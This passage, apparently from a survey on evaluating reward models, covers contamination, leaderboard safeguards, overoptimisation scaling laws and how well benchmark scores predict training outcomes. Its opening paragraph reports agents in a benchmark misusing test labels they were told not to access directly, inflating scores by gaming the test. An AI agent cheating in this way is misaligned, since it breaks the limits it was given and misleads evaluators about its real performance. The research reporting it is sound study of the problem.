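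AI agents can overfit in this way even when no competitor plans it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task in which every label was a coin flip, so no honest method could beat 50%. The agents could read the public test labels but were told to use them only through the scoring program. LLM judges found cheating in the agent's final solution in 16.3% of verdicts on this task. In those cases, the median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 percentage points.

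Two methods from 2015 limit what each submission reveals. In the reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, the developer has one labelled set and a server holds a second, hidden one. The server compares the model's scores on both. If the scores are close, it returns only the score on the developer's own set, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. A model with a RETA of 1.10 on the open set and 1.05 on the hidden one might get back 1.053. The hidden set can serve a very large number of submissions as long as few of them overfit.

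The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is a scoring method for leaderboards. The server changes a competitor's displayed score only when a submission beats it by at least a set step, and it rounds the new score to that step. Submissions that fall short therefore reveal very little. With a step of 0.01 and a displayed RETA of 1.05, a submission at 1.057 changes nothing, while one at 1.063 raises the display to 1.06.

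Neither method can protect the RETA pool while its labels are public, since anyone can compute exact scores. Even with hidden labels, 100 prompts would be too few for fine distinctions. A step of 0.01 is only twice the chance error assumed above, yet it would hide the difference between RMv2 and Starling-7B. Blum and Hardt's guarantee for k submissions and n test items has an error proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 20 submissions and 100 items, this is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, before any constant factor, so the guarantee is almost useless here.

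A builder could spend the same labelling budget on 400 prompts with 64 answers each. This would halve the error from the choice of prompts, but the best-of-n curve would stop at n = 64, and rare errors at the top of the ranking would be harder to find.

### What the remedies cost

The label prices below are what Chen and colleagues paid in 2024. The price of human labels assumes the pace and wage used earlier.

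| Remedy | Approximate cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels from GPT-4 Turbo | $199, plus a server | An owner can buy similar labels for about $200 |
| Hidden labels from people | $15,000, plus a server | Repeated submissions still reveal information |
| A new pool every quarter | $800 a year, plus rerunning older models | Developers can tune to the current pool |
| 25 new prompts every quarter | $200 a year, plus rerunning older models on them | Three-quarters of the labels are already public |
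| Marking entries by openness | Almost nothing | It does not detect contamination |

The shared pool is convenient for a closed model's owner mainly because the owner can compute the result privately, and hiding the labels would prevent that. Hidden labels work best when they come from people or from an undisclosed mix of judges. Wang cites Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example of a test with closed data.

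Fresh labels are cheap when a language model supplies them. They are most useful for testing a reward model that was finished before the new pool appeared, since it can't have been trained on that pool. A large drop in score from the old pool to the new one would be a warning sign that the model was trained on the old labels, though the new prompts might also be harder. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, gave similar protection by using unpublished prompts, but its labels are now public too, so that protection weakens with each new generation of models.

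Another option is to buy new labels only where reward models disagree, as Luo and colleagues did with prompts they had rewritten to reduce contamination. But the cost grows with the number of pairs of models. At ten verdicts per pair, 73 models would need more verdicts than the RETA pool has labels. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 26 million preference pairs came last. That would be consistent with contamination, but it could also be because the cases were deliberately chosen to be extreme.

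### Do the rules favour secrecy?

Wang argues that public benchmarks penalise developers who publish their training data. Outsiders can search that data and flag any overlap with the benchmark, while developers who hide their data avoid this scrutiny. He compares this to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they pay only an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. He fears that open developers might give up in the same way.

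Skywork's history supports the first part of the argument. It published its 2024 dataset, and an outsider found the overlap within weeks. It did not publish the 2025 dataset, and the strongest evidence against the resulting model is a test on 154 questions whose result has several possible explanations. Closed models are even harder to check. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a study of a commercial judge, could not rule out contamination because the training data are secret, and had to look for indirect signs.

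The prediction that open developers will leave is weaker. Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market cannot learn a car's quality before they pay, but anyone can download an open-weight reward model and try it on private prompts. Disclosure can also help a developer, as it did when Skywork published a cleaned dataset and its retrained models kept their scores. Wang offers no evidence that anyone has stopped publishing. As an author of public preference datasets, he also belongs to the group he considers disadvantaged.

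His most immediate proposal is to mark every leaderboard entry as open-source, open-weight or closed. RewardBench's contamination flag gives developers a reason to hide their data. This mark would be an improvement because it would show when they had hidden it. A single mark would still miss leaks in the base model. Separate marks for the preference data and the base model's data would take no more work, and would show which of the two an outsider can search.

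## Does a good score carry over to training and to new tasks?

A reward model can score well on a test it has never seen and still make a language model worse when used to train it. Training shifts the language model towards answers that the test may not contain, and the harder a developer optimises for the reward model's score, the more the answers change. A test score is therefore more informative for some uses than for others.

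### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues first measured this effect systematically, in experiments published in October 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

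One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model scored this answer 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt can vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

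Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means a stronger decline. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The constants in this table are invented, to show the shapes:

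| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 4 nats (n of about 147) | 7.4 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 16 nats | 55 nats |

In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning had to move further from its starting point than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

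The second formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality for such methods, and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

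In a side result, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever their size and training data. If this were generally true, an ordinary accuracy test would be enough. But their held-out comparisons came from the same language model and the same gold model as the rest of the experiment, so the conditions were about as favourable as possible.

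Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing distance from the starting model worked much like stopping training early, and did not change the gold score reached at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, an evaluator could remove the confounding effect that worried Chen and colleagues by comparing trained models at equal distances.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

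The safe distance depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derives a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the distance in nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

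The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about which of the remaining answers are good. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. The rule also implies that ten times as much data justifies going about 2.3 nats further, since log 10 is 2.3.

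For the smallest reward models, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, which rules it out. In all the tests, the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model. They left actual training for future work.

Someone who downloads a reward model with public training data can count the comparisons in that data to judge roughly how cautious to be. The owner of a closed model knows how many comparisons it was trained on, but customers usually don't.

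### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues tested whether a good score carries over to training, with people as the final judges. They chose nine popular reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a random rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's choices.

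The copies were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with some untrained models for comparison. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models had written the answers.

| Reward model behind the copy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
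| None (the original Llama) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% margin of about 10 points. On the site's Elo scale, the best copy's 38-point lead over the original Llama corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. One was Nemotron, by far the largest, which had led RewardBench a few months earlier.

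Accuracy on the benchmark's other set of human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories in which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the scores.

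On the answers checked by programs, accuracy also predicted the outcome better than the height of the best-of-n curve did. This weakens the case for RETA, which is closer to a best-of-n curve than to accuracy. But the result comes from DPO, which learns from answers written in advance. Frick and colleagues expect that curve-based measures may be more useful for reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps writing new answers and overoptimisation is a greater risk.

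Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. This is a good reason not to choose between leading models by their RewardBench rank, but it doesn't show that a low score is better. All nine were near the top of the leaderboard, and differences within such a narrow range may reflect little more than chance or tuning to the benchmark.

The correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation is likely to be weaker for developers whose users make different kinds of requests.

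### Selection and training in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2 with results in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. For the first comparison, Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the selected answers.

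The correlation between benchmark scores and these results was 0.87. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models are treated as independent, but many of them share a base model or training data. The benchmark's factuality section predicted the results best, and its mathematics section was a good guide to results in mathematics and programming. Accuracy on this varied and carefully checked test was a good guide to selection, although Chen and colleagues had concluded that accuracy benchmarks alone cannot establish reliability.

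The score was a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model in 17 reinforcement learning runs and averaged its results on nine tests. The untrained model scored 54.1, and a version that its developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but for reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, results levelled off at about the DPO version's level.

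The top-scoring reward models that did badly because of their lineage were descended from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of Tülu. Both started as Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when a reward model trained only on Skywork's preference data was used for reinforcement learning on Tülu's prompts. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not remove the gap caused by lineage, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

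Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters in training but not in selection. It may be partly because best-of-16 moves only 1.84 nats from the original model, so the reward model scores fairly ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning can move further, to answers that a reward model of another lineage may score inaccurately. The evidence comes from one language model and a handful of mismatched runs, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. All 17 reward models also used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as Tülu, so less closely related models remain untested.

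### Choosing a reward model by its rank

For best-of-n selection, picking a high-ranked reward model is reasonable. For training, rank is a weak predictor of results once a reward model is moderately good, and the top entry may be a worse choice than a lower-ranked one that shares the language model's lineage. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's data and training method to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

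Many developers will find few reward models similar to their own at the top of a leaderboard. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of RewardBench's top 30 entries in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Copying a training recipe onto a different base model also doesn't guarantee the original's score. When Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 different language models on the same data, the best base model of a similar size beat the Llama version by 3% to 14%. How far the base model had already been trained mattered too. Starting from the raw Llama 3.1 8B gave a RewardBench score of 72.9, while starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same model after instruction training, gave 84.2.

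Anyone can follow the advice to copy a recipe if the preference data are public. If the weights are open but the data are secret, a developer can still see which model the reward model was built from. A customer of a closed reward model may know neither the data nor the base model, and has to run a trial to find out whether the reward model works for them. The laboratory that owns it can build it from the same language model that it plans to train. The reward model could therefore work well for its owner and poorly for a customer, even though its benchmark score is the same for both.

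### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for LLM judges. It compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, for instance, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%. It then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but quality improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

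The judges' written reasons showed a difference that did not show up in their accuracy. In one illustration, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a judge picks the better, more sympathetic of two replies, but only because it contains a bulleted list, so a language model trained on such verdicts will learn to write lists.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B chose correctly 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%, but their reasons were unsound in 40% and 59% of those correct verdicts, respectively. Their fidelity scores are therefore 44.5% and 30.6%.

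Across seven judges, the fidelity score was much more closely correlated with the results of training:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide for the other six judges, and checking the reasons was valuable mainly because it exposed RRM-32B. Two of the six were the researchers' own, trained to give reasons that match such references. All seven runs trained the same language model.

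The method doesn't work on a trained scorer that returns only a number. For LLM judges, open or closed, it needs reference explanations as well as labels. In this study Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and also checked the judges against them, so the fidelity score may favour judges that reason like Gemini.

### Personal preferences and open-ended tasks

A reward model that recognises generally good answers may not recognise the answer a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has one answer that meets that user's personal criteria and one that deliberately avoids them. Human raters judged both kinds of answer to be accurate and helpful in general. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash. The reward models had no information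 about the user, which explains part of the shortfall.

Ma and colleagues then used six trained scorers to guide a small language model with 500 million parameters. The rank correlation between test accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older tests of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Their confidence intervals cover each scorer's accuracy, not the correlation.

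Accuracy can also fail to reflect how finely a judge distinguishes between answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied LLM judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. During training, the language model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training method compared their rewards. The model would have learned nothing from a question if all eight answers had received the same reward.

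Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they led to better language models in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings tested. Across all 16 comparisons, including those with a weaker judge, ratings did better in ten, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence for ratings therefore depends on the stronger judge, and many of the differences were small.

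Selection was more dependable here too. Zhang and colleagues had two judges pick the best of several answers, and the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was a larger model from the same family as one of the judges, which may have raised that judge's results slightly.

### What a fixed pool cannot test

A labelled pool contains only answers that its reference policy happened to write. Suppose Llama 2 7B Chat, which wrote the RETA pool, produces a certain kind of flawed answer once in 100,000 attempts. All 25,600 answers together then have about a 23% chance of including even one example. If a reward model badly overrates such answers, reinforcement learning could make them half of a language model's output at a distance of only

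$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.00001}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99999}\approx 5.1\text{ nats}.$$

In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, training typically covered about twice that distance before quality began to fall. A reward model could have an excellent RETA and still fail in this way.

An evaluator can get some warning of overoptimisation without any training or new labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* weights each answer in a pool in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor from the idealised model of training, where r is the reward model's score, and then averages the oracle's scores. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the oracle scores them 6, 9, 4 and 3. The plain average of the oracle's scores is 5.50. With β = 1, the weights are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the average rises to 6.44. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, nearly all the weight falls on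 the first answer, and the average drops to 6.05, a sign of overoptimisation.

Reweighting cannot add an answer that is missing from the pool. The most extreme weighting puts all the weight on one of the N answers, a distance of log N, or 5.5 nats for 256 answers per prompt. Real training can go further, and it may not follow the ideal formula.

A pool also becomes less useful as language models improve. Two answers from Llama 2 may differ in obvious ways, such as whether they address the question at all, while two answers from a current model may differ only in one subtle error. The old labels are still correct, but they are less informative about the comparisons a reward model has to make today. New tasks have the same effect, because a pool of everyday requests for help contains nothing about tasks such as operating a computer.

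### Which changes need new labels

The table uses the price that Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4 Turbo's labels.

| Change | New labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another reward model | None | $0 |
| Another value of η, or of n up to 256 | None | $0 |
| One additional prompt | 256 | $2 |
| A newer language model as reference policy | 25,600 | $199 |
| A different standard of quality, such as brevity | 25,600, for the same answers | $199 |
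| A check on one language model after training | 800, for eight answers to each prompt | $6 |

The last check needs few oracle labels because it only has to show whether average quality rose or fell. It does not rank reward models, and it can't be done without paying for training. A developer could run it several times during training and stop when the oracle's average score begins to fall while the reward model's continues to rise.

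New labels are also useful for updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing training into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gain would increase by $b\,d\log k$. With the invented constants used above for reinforcement learning and a total distance of 16 nats, so that d = 4, four stages would raise the gain from 1.23 to 4.00. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the stages become too short. Still, it suggests why labels for the language model's current answers are more useful than additional labels for its old ones.

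Chen and colleagues leave the link between RETA and training for later work. A direct test would train copies of one language model with different reward models of the same lineage, then have the oracle score their answers. With ten reward models, 100 prompts and eight answers to each prompt, the 8,000 labels would cost about $62, and the ten training runs would be the main expense.
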